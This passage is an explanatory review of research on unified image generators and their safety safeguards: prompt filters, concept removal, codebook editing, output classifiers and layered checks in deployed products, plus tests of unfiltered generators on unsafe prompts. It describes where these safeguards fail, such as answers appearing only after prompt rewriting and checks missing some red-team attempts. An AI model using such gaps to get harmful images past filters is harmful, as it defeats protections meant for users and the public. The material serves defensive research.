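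The gains are clearest on complicated prompts. When Ren and colleagues replaced T5, an older text encoder, with Qwen3 in their diffusion system, the GenEval score rose from 0.70 to 0.79. The score for single-object prompts stayed at 0.98, but the score for position rose from 0.45 to 0.69 and the score for counting rose from 0.50 to 0.65. Rewriting the prompt helped with either encoder, though with Qwen3 it helped less than UniReasoner's full process of drafting and criticism.

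This comparison shows that a better language model can help a diffusion model put the right things in the right places. It doesn't show what happens without any text training, because both T5 and Qwen3 learned from text.

### Visual knowledge from text

The MIT drawing experiments suggested that language models learn a fair amount about shapes and layout from text. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) investigated which kinds of text teach this. They trained language models with 340 million to 13 billion parameters on text alone, then connected each to a vision encoder and fine-tuned it to answer questions about pictures. Models trained on more text generally gave better answers.

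The group then trained 16 models of 3 billion parameters, each on a different kind of text. The models trained on code, mathematics and academic writing were among the best at answering questions about counting and spatial relations. The model trained on ordinary web pages was best at recognising what was in a picture, especially small objects. A small amount of text describing the visible world was useful, but adding more soon stopped helping. Adding text that involves reasoning kept helping until it made up about 75% of the training text.

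The best mixture in one search had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description. It averaged 32.7% on the picture questions, only two points more than the worst mixture. The group concludes that the ability to reason about pictures comes largely from text, while recognising what is in them depends more on the vision encoder and later training with images. These models only answered questions, so the results don't show that the same knowledge would help a model draw.

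In *MetaMorph*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2024) come closer to testing that. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to produce 64 vectors per picture, of the kind SigLIP computes from real images, and a diffusion model turned the vectors into pixels. When they trained the language model only to make pictures, its pictures were still poor after more than 3 million captioned images, with an FID of about 40. When they also trained it on other visual tasks, mainly answering questions about images and videos, it produced usable pictures after just 5,000 captioned images, and the gains levelled off at around 200,000.

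The small number is a little misleading, because SigLIP and the diffusion model had already learned from large collections of images. Tong and colleagues also didn't train a version of Llama with random starting weights, so we don't know how much its text training contributed. But when they asked for the animal that results from a monarch caterpillar's metamorphosis, the model drew a butterfly, a fact it most likely learned from text. This is a single example, but the two controlled comparisons didn't include requests of this kind.

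### Answers that come from the text module

In *Pixel is All You Need*, Chu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether image generators can work out an answer themselves. They made 1,995 cards, each with a printed question and an empty answer box, and told each system to complete them. Some questions only required copying a string of characters. Others asked for a sum, a fact or information about coloured shapes on the card.

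In one condition, a language model first read the card and wrote a detailed prompt, which often contained the answer. Another condition used the same prompt with only the answer removed.

| System | Card and fixed instruction | Rewritten prompt | Rewritten prompt, answer deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3 (video) | 1.4% | 98.3% | 0% |
| LongCat-Image-Edit | 0% | 20.4% | 0% |
| FLUX.3-klein | 0% | 83.4% | 0% |
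| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 0% | 86% | 0% |

The generators couldn't find the answers, although they were able to draw them. GPT-Image-2.5 got 98% right and Nano Banana 2.1 got 92%. But outsiders can't switch off the text steps in those products, so these scores don't show what their image generators could do alone.

An image generator can fail to write the answer to a question even when it has access to that answer. In Qwen-Image-2.1, a text encoder passes numbers to the image generator. Chu and colleagues converted these numbers back into likely words, and for 140 of 150 factual questions, the start of the right answer was among the ten most likely. The generator wrote none of those 140 answers. It had learned to draw what a prompt describes, which requires extracting different information from the numbers than answering a question does.

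SenseNova, a unified model, shows the same dependence on written text. It got 96% right when it could write out its reasoning before drawing. Its pictures were correct 99% of the time when the reasoning contained the answer and 10% of the time when it didn't.

Further training of the image generators barely helped. After this training, four of them could copy text from the card 80% to 93% of the time, but they answered no more than 2% of the sums and factual questions correctly, even on the cards they had trained on.

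A safeguard that checks only the user's request can miss words that first appear in the rewritten prompt. For example, if a user asks for a sign naming the capital of Spain, the word "Madrid" may not appear until the prompt is rewritten.

### Reasoning in pixels

Chu and colleagues then trained new models whose inputs and outputs are only pictures. These models are small, with 7.6 million to 458 million parameters, and use a method closely related to diffusion. A model is given a question on a canvas and draws a line of working. The new canvas becomes its next input, and this repeats until the model writes an answer.

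At 130 million parameters, one of these models solved 78.6% of new word problems when it drew its working step by step. A model that had to draw the answer in one go solved 1.2%. Larger models also made fewer mistakes per step on text problems, following a regular pattern:

error per step ∝ N^(−0.36)

Here N is the number of parameters, so doubling the model's size cuts the error by about 22%. The group fitted this curve to models of up to 130 million parameters, and the curve's prediction for the 458-million-parameter model was within 2% of the measured error.

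Reinforcement learning also raised one model's accuracy on word problems from 23.7% to 84.6%, while ordinary training with the same compute reached at most 39.0%.

Working in pixels therefore doesn't prevent current generators from reasoning. Chu and colleagues blame the generators' training, which teaches them to draw what a text prompt describes. But the new models did learn from text in a sense, since their training pictures contained printed questions and correct worked solutions. They also practised only ten kinds of problem. The results show that a model can learn to reason without text tokens, but not that it could gain a language model's broad knowledge that way.

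### Whether the results conflict

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, because they measured different things.

| Study | Model | Training on images | What it measured | Was there a version without text training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 billion parameters | 134 million captioned images | Token loss, FID | Yes |
| Chandrasegaran and colleagues, controlled tests | 0.5 to 0.6 billion | About 100 million captioned images | Token loss, gFD | Yes |
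| Yu and colleagues, encoder test | 3 billion | Over 4 billion captioned or labelled images | Token loss | Yes, but the other version's early training included images |
| Tong and colleagues | 8 billion | Up to 5 million captioned images, plus other visual tasks | FID, CLIP similarity | No |
| Ren and colleagues | Qwen3 with a frozen diffusion model | 80,000 training steps | GenEval, DPG-Bench | No |
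| Han and colleagues | 0.3 to 13 billion | 1 million captioned images, plus 2 million image instructions | Answers about pictures | Yes |

The controlled comparisons of image generators mostly measured how realistic the pictures looked. They are good evidence that text training does little for realism, at least in models of about a billion parameters or fewer that have plenty of captioned images to learn from. Ren and colleagues measured whether pictures matched difficult prompts, and found that a stronger language model helped a great deal. The two findings are compatible because knowing how to count, for example, helps a model draw four apples without making their texture more realistic.

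The models also differed in whether they still had their language skills when they made the pictures. Zhang and colleagues' model had lost them, but UniReasoner depends on them because its language model writes a criticism of each draft.

When a single model draws without writing anything down first, text training probably helps with requests that depend on outside knowledge, but none of these studies measured by how much. The butterfly example suggests that text training can supply missing facts. However, Qwen-Image-2.1 failed to use answers that its own text encoder had passed on, which suggests that a model won't always use the facts it has.

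### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would train three versions of one network on the same captioned images, in the same order and for the same number of steps. The first would start from random weights. The second would start from a text-trained model and train only on captioned images, as in the 2023 comparison. The third would start from the same text-trained model but also train on enough ordinary text to preserve its language skills.

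Each version would need several runs with different seeds and its own best learning rate, since the rate made a difference of 16 points in the Qwen3 test. The experiment should also include models with well over a billion parameters, because smaller language models have less knowledge to contribute. Running everything with two image tokenizers, one designed to rebuild pixels and one that ties tokens to meanings, would test Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that the tokenizer matters.

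The researchers would then score realism and prompt-following separately. Some prompts should depend on facts that appear in the ordinary text but in none of the captions. For the butterfly, they would remove every caption that connects it with a caterpillar. The models would draw these pictures first without writing any text, then again with written reasoning allowed. Comparing the two attempts would show how much of the benefit comes from knowledge inside the model and how much from putting the answer into words before drawing.

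## Safeguards for image generators and what each assumes

If a model can use facts from text in its pictures, as the butterfly example suggests, keeping harmful images out of its training data may not keep them out of its output. Filtering the training data is only the first safeguard. Developers can also check the request, change the model so that it is less likely to draw certain things, and check the finished picture.

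Most of these methods date from when image generators were diffusion models with a separate text encoder, which turned the prompt into vectors. Each method relies on a property of the generator that a language model may not have.

| Safeguard | What goes in | What comes out | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | A collection of images and captions | A smaller collection | A model can't draw what it hasn't seen |
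| Prompt filter | The user's request | Permission or a refusal | The words show what the picture will contain |
| Changes to the model | The trained model and examples of what to avoid | A model that draws some things less often | Developers can name the harmful content and find where the model stores it |
| Output classifier | The finished picture | Permission or a block | There are pixels to inspect |

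### Filtered training data

Before training a model, developers run classifiers over the images in its dataset and discard those labelled as harmful. For Images 2.5, OpenAI used safety classifiers to reduce harmful material, including sexual content involving minors, and other filters to reduce personal information.

Filtering harmful images out of the training data reduces harmful output but can still leave a lot of it. In *SafeText*, Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025) compared versions 1.4 and 2.1 of the open diffusion model Stable Diffusion, treating 2.1 as the same model retrained on harmless images. On seven sets of prompts designed to produce nudity, version 2.1 showed 55% to 79% fewer exposed body parts. They attribute the remaining nudity to the model's ability to assemble a harmful image from parts of harmless ones. The filter may also have missed some images, and the two versions have different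 text encoders, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

An image generator built on a language model also learns from text, which image filtering doesn't remove. Its training text may describe what a banned symbol looks like or how the parts of a weapon fit together. In the earlier experiments, text training taught models about shapes and layout but didn't make their images more realistic. Text can therefore probably teach a model the layout of a symbol or a labelled diagram, but not the look of skin or blood. If so, filtering images should work better against realistic nudity and gore than against hateful symbols and dangerous instructions. This is a prediction, since none of those experiments involved filtered images.

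Developers could filter the text too, but a chatbot that has never read about a hate symbol can't recognise a request for one.

### Prompt filters

The simplest prompt filter searches the request for forbidden words. Liu, Khakzar and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Guard*, built one that looks for forbidden ideas instead. It uses the vectors that the generator's text encoder already computes for the prompt. A small trained layer compares these with the vectors for a concept such as "murder", gives more weight to the relevant words, and produces one vector for the prompt and one for the concept. In training, the vector for "a man gets murdered" moves towards the one for "murder", while the vector for "a man gets kissed" moves away from it. The filter then applies a simple rule:

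block the prompt if distance(prompt, concept) < γ for any concept on the list

The distance depends on the angle between the two vectors. The developers choose the threshold γ using test prompts, and they can add a concept to the list without retraining.

Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts based on 723 harmful concepts, along with a harmless version of each prompt. The table shows how often three filters classified the prompts correctly. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

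| Filter | Concept named directly | Synonym | Disguised wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 80.5% | 54.9% | 58.7% |
| Latent Guard | 86.8% | 82.8% | 82.9% |
| Language model with 7 billion parameters | 74.7% | 76.4% | 86.7% |

These results are from 2024 and use the kind of text encoder found in Stable Diffusion. Latent Guard was also fast, adding about a millisecond per prompt, compared with 383 milliseconds for the language model. But it relies heavily on its list. On a separate collection of real prompts, its accuracy fell from 79% with the full list to 60% with half of it.

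A unified model has no separate text encoder for such a filter to use. Developers could attach a small encoder just for filtering, but it would interpret prompts less accurately than the generator does. If butterflies were forbidden, a small encoder might pass the request about the monarch caterpillar, and the generator would then draw the butterfly.

A language model can close much of this gap by judging the request itself. The language model in the table did worse than Latent Guard on two of the three tests, but it was a small "uncensored" model, far weaker than the ones in today's chatbots. OpenAI now has language models check each request against its rules before the image model receives it. A second check covers all the text sent to the image tool, so it should catch words such as "Madrid" that the chatbot adds when it rewrites a prompt.

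A cautious language model also refuses acceptable requests. OpenAI (2025) replayed thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get past the safeguards on GPT-4o's image generation. With only the prompt and output checks, 4.5% of the results broke the rules. Adding the chat model's own refusals lowered this to 2.9%, but raised the share of acceptable requests refused from 5.9% to 14.4%. Ordinary users would probably get fewer wrong refusals, because their requests look less suspicious than a tester's.

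### Changing the text encoder

A filter blocks a prompt, whereas SafeText lets the prompt through and changes how the generator interprets it. Hu and colleagues retrained only the text encoder, using 30,000 safe and 30,000 unsafe prompts. The training minimises this quantity:

loss = average change in vectors for safe prompts − λ × average change in vectors for unsafe prompts

The encoder therefore learns to leave the vectors for safe prompts unchanged and to give unsafe prompts very different ones. The weight of the second aim is λ, set to 0.2.

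For unsafe prompts, they measured only the change in a vector's direction, because direction mattered most. Rotating the vectors reduced exposed body parts by 99.3%, compared with 35.7% for lengthening them by a similar amount.

On Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, SafeText removed at least 98.4% of exposed body parts on all seven sets of prompts. On five other diffusion models, it removed between 90.2% and 99.8%. SafeText also changed harmless pictures much less than six rival methods did. All these tests concerned nudity, so they don't show whether the method works for violence or hateful symbols.

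SafeText makes the text encoder's vectors for unsafe prompts meaningless. This harms nothing else, because the encoder only guides the picture. In many unified models, the same weights that interpret a drawing request also answer medical questions and recognise requests that the model should refuse. Making their output meaningless for sensitive subjects could damage all of these abilities. A design such as Bridge, which has separate weights for text and for making pictures, might avoid the problem if developers changed only the picture weights. Hu and colleagues tested SafeText only on diffusion models.

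### Removing a concept from a diffusion model

Concept removal changes the part of the model that makes the picture. The best-known version for diffusion models, Erased Stable Diffusion, starts with two copies of the generator. One stays fixed and the other learns. The fixed copy estimates the noise in a picture twice, once with the unwanted concept as its prompt and once with no prompt. According to Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Obliviate*, the learning copy then trains towards this target:

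target noise = noise without prompt − η × (noise with concept − noise without prompt)

loss = ‖learning copy's noise with concept − target noise‖²

This is classifier-free guidance in reverse, and η sets how far it moves the estimate away from the concept. If a noise value is 0.1 without a prompt and 0.4 with the concept, and η is 1, the target is 0.1 − 1 × (0.4 − 0.1) = −0.2.

The method assumes that the concept comes from the words, which isn't always true even of diffusion models. Recent ones such as FLUX.1-kontext can edit an uploaded picture, which may already contain the harmful content. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Safe In-context Image Generation in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, found that the prompt has most of its influence in about the first three steps of generation, while an uploaded picture influences the result through most of the process. Removal based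 on words therefore misses a lot in editing. Their alternative finds the patches that start to resemble known harmful ones and limits how much they can affect the rest of the picture. It removed the target concept 91% of the time in new pictures and 77% in edits. Chatbots with native image generation also accept uploads, so they have the same problem.

### Restating the method for tokens

A token-based generator doesn't estimate noise, only scores for the codebook entries, which the software converts into probabilities. The token numbers are only labels, so token 7 is no more like token 8 than like token 900, and there is no sense in moving a token number "away" from a concept. The scores can go up or down, however, so Shakibania and colleagues apply the same formula to them:

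target score = score without prompt − η × (score with concept − score without prompt)

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. With the concept in the prompt, the first scores 3 and the second scores 1, which gives the first a probability of 88%. Without a prompt, both score 1. If η is 1, the first token's target score is 1 − 2 = −1 and the second's stays at 1. The first token's target probability is then 12%.

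Instead of squaring differences in noise, the loss compares two sets of probabilities:

loss = average over positions of Σ p(target) × log[p(target) / p(learning copy)]

The sum covers every entry in the codebook, and the loss is zero when the learning copy's probabilities equal the target's.

Changing the formula isn't enough, because two separate runs of a token-based model produce two different pictures, whereas a diffusion model can make both estimates from the same noisy picture. By the 500th token, one run may be drawing a shoulder and the other a cloud, so the difference in their scores has little to do with the concept. When Shakibania and colleagues compared separate runs of a unified model called Liquid, its pictures deteriorated well before it stopped drawing the Coca-Cola logo. They solved this by having the fixed copy draw the concept first, then using that unfinished picture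 for both sets of scores.

Two other changes helped. The first was training on every position in the picture, which showed results within 20 steps, while training on one position at a time had removed nothing after 40. The second was training the model towards a full set of probabilities instead of a single "correct" token, because many different tokens would suit a patch of background. Liquid's FID rose from 14.2 to 23.2 with a single token, but only to 15.4 with the full set.

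### Concept removal in token-based models

An earlier paper, *EAR* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), first applied the diffusion method without these changes, to random patches in Janus-Pro, the unified model from the decoder experiments. The pictures got worse, and removing "nudity" did not stop the model from responding to "naked". The paper attributes this to the language model, which connects each concept with many related words. Its own method trains on groups of neighbouring tokens and skips the groups where the concept makes little difference. On average across churches, Van Gogh's style and nudity, this method removed the concept 79% of the time.

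*Closing the Safety Gap* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) deals with Infinity, a model that first generates a tiny grid of tokens for the whole picture and then adds larger, more detailed grids. A small error in an early grid grows in the later ones, and applying the diffusion method unchanged ruined the pictures. During training, the researchers therefore gave the model earlier grids from a harmless version of the picture.

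Infinity also represents each token as a string of bits. Zhong and colleagues scored each bit as a yes-or-no prediction, and left a token alone if fewer than a quarter of its bits were wrong. The number of sensitive features that a nudity detector found fell from 158 to 5, while older methods adapted to the same setup left between 20 and 122. Detections of common content, which they wanted to keep, also fell from 112 to 57, so the method is less precise than "surgical" in the subtitle suggests.

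Obliviate, the method by Shakibania and colleagues, has been tried on more models. The table gives the share of pictures in which automatic detectors found the unwanted content, before and after removal.

| Model | Nudity | Gore | Coca-Cola branding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | 45.8% → 3.7% | 87.7% → 39.1% | 94.6% → 5.2% |
| Emu3-Gen | 45.9% → 5.0% | 86.9% → 56.8% | 98.7% → 4.1% |
| Janus-Pro | 62.1% → 18.1% | 94.7% → 77.8% | 87.8% → 0.2% |

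A logo always looks much the same, so it is easy to remove. Gore can take many forms, and most of it remained in two of the three models. The results also depend on how developers describe the concept. In Emu3-Gen, nudity remained in 28% of pictures with a short description and in 5% with a fuller one. The short name worked well for the logo, but a detailed description of the lettering and colours left the branding in 91% of pictures.

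Removing several things at once is harder still. When Shakibania and colleagues removed one or two kinds of object from Janus-Pro, those objects disappeared completely. The average detection rate for the removed objects rose to 12% with three kinds, 25% with four and 48% with five. OpenAI sorts forbidden pictures into nine broad categories, each covering many things, so concept removal in its present form couldn't enforce a company's whole policy. The researchers also leave open how well their method would resist prompts designed to defeat it.

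In the object experiment, Janus-Pro's score on a test of recognising objects in pictures barely changed, so removal seems to do little harm to the model's understanding, which it needs to spot bad requests. But that understanding may also let the model describe a removed logo or write it as SVG.

### Changing the codebook

Concept removal changes which tokens the model picks, whereas *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) changes what the tokens stand for by editing their codebook vectors. The models it studies use each new token's vector to help choose the next token, so these edits affect the whole picture.

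The method needs no human labels. The model generates pictures from prompts that share a harmful theme, then labels which pictures are harmful. For each harmful picture, it makes the prompt safe with as few changes as possible and generates a new picture. This produces pairs of pictures that should differ mainly in the harmful content.

The researchers then subtract the codebook vectors for each safe picture from those for its harmful partner and average the results over all the pairs. Differences in the background should mostly cancel out. A standard technique called singular value decomposition finds the directions that account for most of what remains. The researchers keep the top eight, which they call the harmful space, and remove them from every vector in the codebook:

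new codebook = old codebook × (I − P)

Here P is the matrix that picks out the part of a vector lying in the harmful space, and I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged.

The three-entry codebook from the tokenizer example had the vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 1). If the first number represented the harmful direction, removing it would leave (0, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1). The first two tokens would be identical, so the model would lose a distinction that harmless pictures may need. Real vectors have many more numbers, but removing a direction still loses some detail. The CLIP score for harmless prompts fell from 30.5 to 26.1.

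To recover the detail, the researchers trained the codebook on safe pictures, allowing only changes outside the harmful space. This brought the CLIP score back to 30.2. They then repeated the process with more pairs, and the improvement leveled off after about three rounds. Repeating the process without adding pairs helped only a little. With the same 300 pairs, detected sexual content fell from 12.8% to 4.7% in one round and to 4.1% in three.

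For the smaller Janus-Pro model, with 1 billion parameters, the shares of pictures that detectors flagged were as follows.

| Category | Original codebook | Safe codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 12% | 4% |
| Violence | 39% | 21% |
| Hate | 38% | 19% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 23% |
| Illegal activity | 25% | 17% |
| Harassment | 31% | 15% |
| Shocking | 53% | 32% |

Five other models gave similar results. The method works across many categories with little loss of picture quality, but outside sexual content it removes only about a third to a half of what the detectors find. One reason may be that a codebook entry describes a small patch, while harm often depends on how patches fit together. A hateful symbol can consist of only plain black and white patches, and no change to the codebook can remove it without affecting every other black and white picture.

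Measured against human judgement on 500 images, the model's accuracy in judging its own pictures was between 78% and 91%, depending on the category, while specialised detectors reached 68% to 83%. The detectors' errors cast some doubt on the results in the table, which also come from specialised detectors. The model is weaker on subtle cases. On prompts related to fraud, its own labels reduced harmful output from 22% to 17%, while human labels reduced it to 14%. The researchers acknowledge that a model's labelling mistakes can carry over into the corrected codebook.

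They also report that changing the codebook works better than changing the model's weights, which only reduced sexual content to 7.5% and damaged the pictures much more. But they changed the weights using a method adapted from one designed to stop language models from making things up. They didn't compare their codebook with *EAR* or *Obliviate*, so it is unclear which approach is better.

A safe codebook can't work for models that predict continuous values, because they don't use a codebook. In hybrids such as GLM-Image, the diffusion decoder would need its own safeguards.

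### Output classifiers

An output classifier scores how likely a finished picture is to contain each kind of forbidden content and blocks the picture if any score is too high. NudeNet, for example, detects exposed body parts. An output classifier works equally well on pictures from a diffusion model and pictures made from image tokens, because it doesn't use anything inside the generator. But it can't run until the picture is finished, which can take minutes with a large model, while a prompt filter can block a request almost immediately.

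An output classifier also protects only services that run it. People who download an open model can leave the classifier out, which is the main reason to change the model itself.

Older classifiers look for content such as nudity and blood, but newer generators can also write paragraphs and draw detailed diagrams, so a check on their output must be able to read text in images. OpenAI tested whether Images 2.5 could reveal dangerous knowledge this way. It gave the model questions about biology and hacking, had it write its working and answer inside a picture, and graded the answer. The model stayed below the company's "High" risk thresholds, but OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards to the pictures anyway.

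### The layers in a deployed product

OpenAI combines these layers in Images 2.5, according to its September 2026 description. After the language models check the request, a "safety reasoning model", which handles both text and pictures, checks everything that goes into the image generator. It checks an uploaded picture together with the instruction, because a harmless photograph and a harmless-sounding instruction can produce a harmful edit. The same model checks the finished picture before the user sees it. For biological risks, OpenAI also reviews conversations afterwards and suspends some accounts.

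GPT-4o's image generation already had chat refusals, prompt blocking and output blocking in March 2025. The main change since then is that models that can reason about a request's intent now do much of the checking. The safeguards, like the generators, therefore rely more on language models than before.

How much each layer matters depends on the content. OpenAI tested Images 2.5 with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. For sexual content, the main model produced a safe picture 10% of the time, and the checks blocked 89% of the attempts. For political content, the main model produced a safe picture 90% of the time, and the checks blocked 9% of the attempts.

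Among the attempts that didn't end in a safe picture, the checks missed fewer than 1% for sexual content but about 22% for violent and nonviolent wrongdoing. Nudity is visible in the picture itself, while a picture that helps someone commit a crime may look ordinary. The published percentages are probably based on small numbers, since they would fit one missed picture for sexual content and seven for wrongdoing. In July 2026, Axios also reported failures by ChatGPT and Grok outside such tests.

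## What tests of unsafe image generation have found

Test results for a finished product such as Images 2.5 depend on both the generator and the checks around it. To test the generator alone, researchers have to switch off the checks, which in practice they can do only with open models.

### Seven generators without their filters

*When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (Leng, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared two diffusion models with five unified models in this way. The diffusion models were Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and a faster version, Large Turbo. The unified models were Janus, its successor Janus-Pro, ByteDance's Bagel, TokenFlow and VILA-U.

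The 1,184 prompts covered sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content. Five hundred came from posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board known for abusive language, and 404 from Lexica, a website that hosts AI-generated images with their prompts. Another 220 came from I2P, a standard collection of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images. The researchers made 30 more by putting unsafe phrases into a fixed template, and another 30 by rewriting those as long, detailed sentences.

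Each model generated ten images per prompt, 82,880 in all. OpenAI's moderation classifier labelled every image safe or unsafe, which gave each prompt an unsafe score:

unsafe score = number of images labelled unsafe / 10

A prompt that produced three unsafe images would score 0.3. On a sample of 400 images, the classifier agreed with human labels 89.2% of the time.

The unified models generally scored higher than the diffusion models, most clearly on the long prompts. On those prompts, the diffusion models averaged 0.280 (Large) and 0.200 (Turbo), while the unified models ranged from 0.300 (TokenFlow) to 0.613 (Janus-Pro). There were only 30 long prompts, and each average covers 300 images. The gap between 0.280 and 0.300 is therefore six images and means little, but Janus-Pro scored more than twice as high as either diffusion model.

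The group then translated the long prompts into Chinese. Both diffusion models scored zero, because their pictures were broken or unrelated to the request. The unified models, Janus and VILA-U, scored 0.183 and 0.243. They evidently understood the Chinese, but they produced more unsafe material in English, where VILA-U scored 0.460 even with a safety filter on.

Leng and colleagues also tried ten sexual prompts that didn't mention gender. The people in Bagel's pictures looked female 80% of the time, compared with 18% for Janus-Pro, so both models were strongly biased, but in opposite directions.

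### Broken pictures that count as safe

Leng and colleagues argue that the unified models score higher because they understand prompts better, not because their safety training is weaker. The diffusion models often responded to 4chan prompts with black patches, meaningless shapes or the words of the prompt written across the picture. The classifier labelled these pictures safe because they showed nothing harmful.

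To test this explanation, the group replaced the unsafe words in 50 of the 4chan prompts with harmless ones, keeping the sentences otherwise similar. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced broken pictures for 80.0% of the unsafe versions and 75.5% of the harmless ones. Turbo produced them for 66.0% and 66.5%. No unified model exceeded 5.5% on either version. Because the harmless wording made so little difference, the broken pictures can't be a hidden defence against forbidden words.

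The researchers also found evidence against a rival explanation, that a unified model elaborates on a vague prompt before drawing it and so makes it more toxic. When they asked Bagel, Janus and Janus-Pro to rephrase the long prompts, the average toxicity score fell from 0.368 to between 0.117 and 0.247. This is not conclusive, because rephrasing a prompt on request may differ from what happens inside the model when it draws.

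The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the broken pictures matter. If they almost always count as safe, then leaving them out gives:

score without broken pictures = unsafe score / (1 − share of broken pictures)

For example, a model with a score of 0.027 and 80% broken pictures would have a corrected score of 0.027 / 0.2 = 0.135. The supplement to *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* gives two versions of the 4chan scores for all seven models. One uses the main classifier after an extra filter removes some images. The other skips that filter but uses a weaker classifier, which agreed with human labels only 73.5% of the time. The table shows both versions after the correction, which assumes that the 50 sampled prompts are typical of all 500.

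| Model | Broken pictures | Main classifier, with filter | Corrected | Weaker classifier, no filter | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Large | 80.0% | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| SD 3.5 Large Turbo | 66.0% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Bagel | 4.5% | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Janus | 4.5% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Janus-Pro | 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| TokenFlow | 0% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
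| VILA-U | 0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

With the main classifier, the correction puts Large among the unified models but leaves Turbo well below them. With the weaker classifier, Turbo is above every unified model except VILA-U, while Large stays at the bottom. Broken pictures seem to explain a good part of the gap on the 4chan prompts, but which diffusion model only appeared safe depends on the classifier. The group didn't count broken pictures on the long prompts, where the gap was clearest.

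Broken pictures may not mean that a model understood the text poorly, either. Image generators learn from captions, which are very different from angry message board posts. A model could fail on such a post because that kind of text is unfamiliar, even if its encoder represents the meaning reasonably well.

The other half of the claim, that safety training isn't the cause, has not been tested. The developers may have filtered their training images to different degrees, which would affect the scores regardless of how well each model understood the prompts.

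### Diffusion models with stronger language encoders

If comprehension causes the gap, a diffusion model that processes its prompts with a modern language model should also produce many unsafe images. Qwen-Image, which uses Qwen2.5-VL to do this, is a good test case.

In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) gave the same unsafe picture requests to Qwen-Image, a diffusion model, and to a range of unified models. Three AI judges rated 73.1% of Qwen-Image's results harmful, compared with 42.6% to 66.8% for the open unified models. This supports the idea that comprehension matters and counts against the idea that unified models are inherently less safe.

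A second comparison is less clear. In *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) ran four diffusion models on all 4,703 prompts in the I2P collection and counted an image as unsafe if either of two detectors flagged it.

| Diffusion model | Text encoder | Unsafe pictures |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | CLIP and T5 | 28.6% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | CLIP and T5 | 30.7% |
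| Z-Image-Turbo | Qwen3 | 30.4% |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | 38.4% |

Qwen-Image again has the highest unsafe rate. Z-Image-Turbo also uses a language model as its encoder, but its rate is close to those of the two FLUX models, which use older encoders. These generators also differ in their training images, so a strong encoder may raise the unsafe rate without fully determining it.

Lee and colleagues also looked for a link between safety and general ability. Across four unified models, they found a correlation of 0.53 between the GenEval score and the rate of harmful results for text-to-image requests. Four models are too few to show much, and the correlation becomes about −0.28 if the rate is averaged over all the image tasks each model supports.

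### The same comparison with a filter on

The supplement to *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* also tests the effect of removing pictures with an ordinary output filter before scoring. On the long prompts, the filter lowered Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large's score from 0.280 to 0.190 and Janus-Pro's from 0.613 to 0.443. It therefore removed about 30% of the unsafe pictures from each, as one would expect of a check that uses only the pixels. TokenFlow's score stayed at 0.300. That model can't draw explicit images, so a filter aimed mainly at sexual content would have had little to remove.

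With the filter on, the unified models still nearly always did worse. Leng and colleagues call them consistently worse, but on the short template prompts the unified model Bagel scored 0.267, slightly better than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large at 0.277.

Changing the classifier affects the scores more than adding the filter does. With the weaker classifier and no filter, Janus scored 0.313 on the long prompts, below both Stable Diffusion models (0.383 and 0.337) and FLUX.1-schnell (0.350). Bagel and Janus-Pro still scored above 0.6. The average unified model in this group produces more unsafe images than the average diffusion model, but the two types overlap too much to predict how a particular model will behave from its type. All seven main models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones.

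### Drawing what a model can't describe

Good comprehension could also make an image generator safer by helping it recognize and refuse unsafe requests. But chatbots learn to refuse mainly through training on text, and this training prevents unsafe images only if it carries over to image generation.

A model can sometimes draw an image accurately from memory but fail to describe it accurately in words. Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025), in *Modal Aphasia*, asked ChatGPT, running GPT-5, to draw nine famous film posters from memory and, in separate conversations, to describe them. They checked both against a list of details for each poster. The drawings got about 6% of the details wrong and the descriptions about 45%. For example, the description of a Harry Potter poster had the hero holding a wand instead of a sword. About three quarters of the errors in the descriptions were wrong or invented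 details rather than omissions. None of the drawings contained an invented character. The researchers named the problem after aphasia, the loss of the ability to produce or understand language.

If ChatGPT uses a separate image model to draw, the poster test may only show that one network memorised the posters better than another. Aerni and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about the system to settle the question. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Grok couldn't reproduce the posters, so they couldn't be used for comparison.

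The group therefore ran controlled experiments on two open unified models, Janus-Pro and Harmon. They trained only the language model in each and froze everything else, so anything new the system learned had to be stored in the part that also writes text.

In the first experiment, both models learned to draw 600 invented people accurately from their names. Each face had a particular eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessory. When asked multiple-choice questions about the same people, the models scored barely above the roughly 20% expected from guessing.

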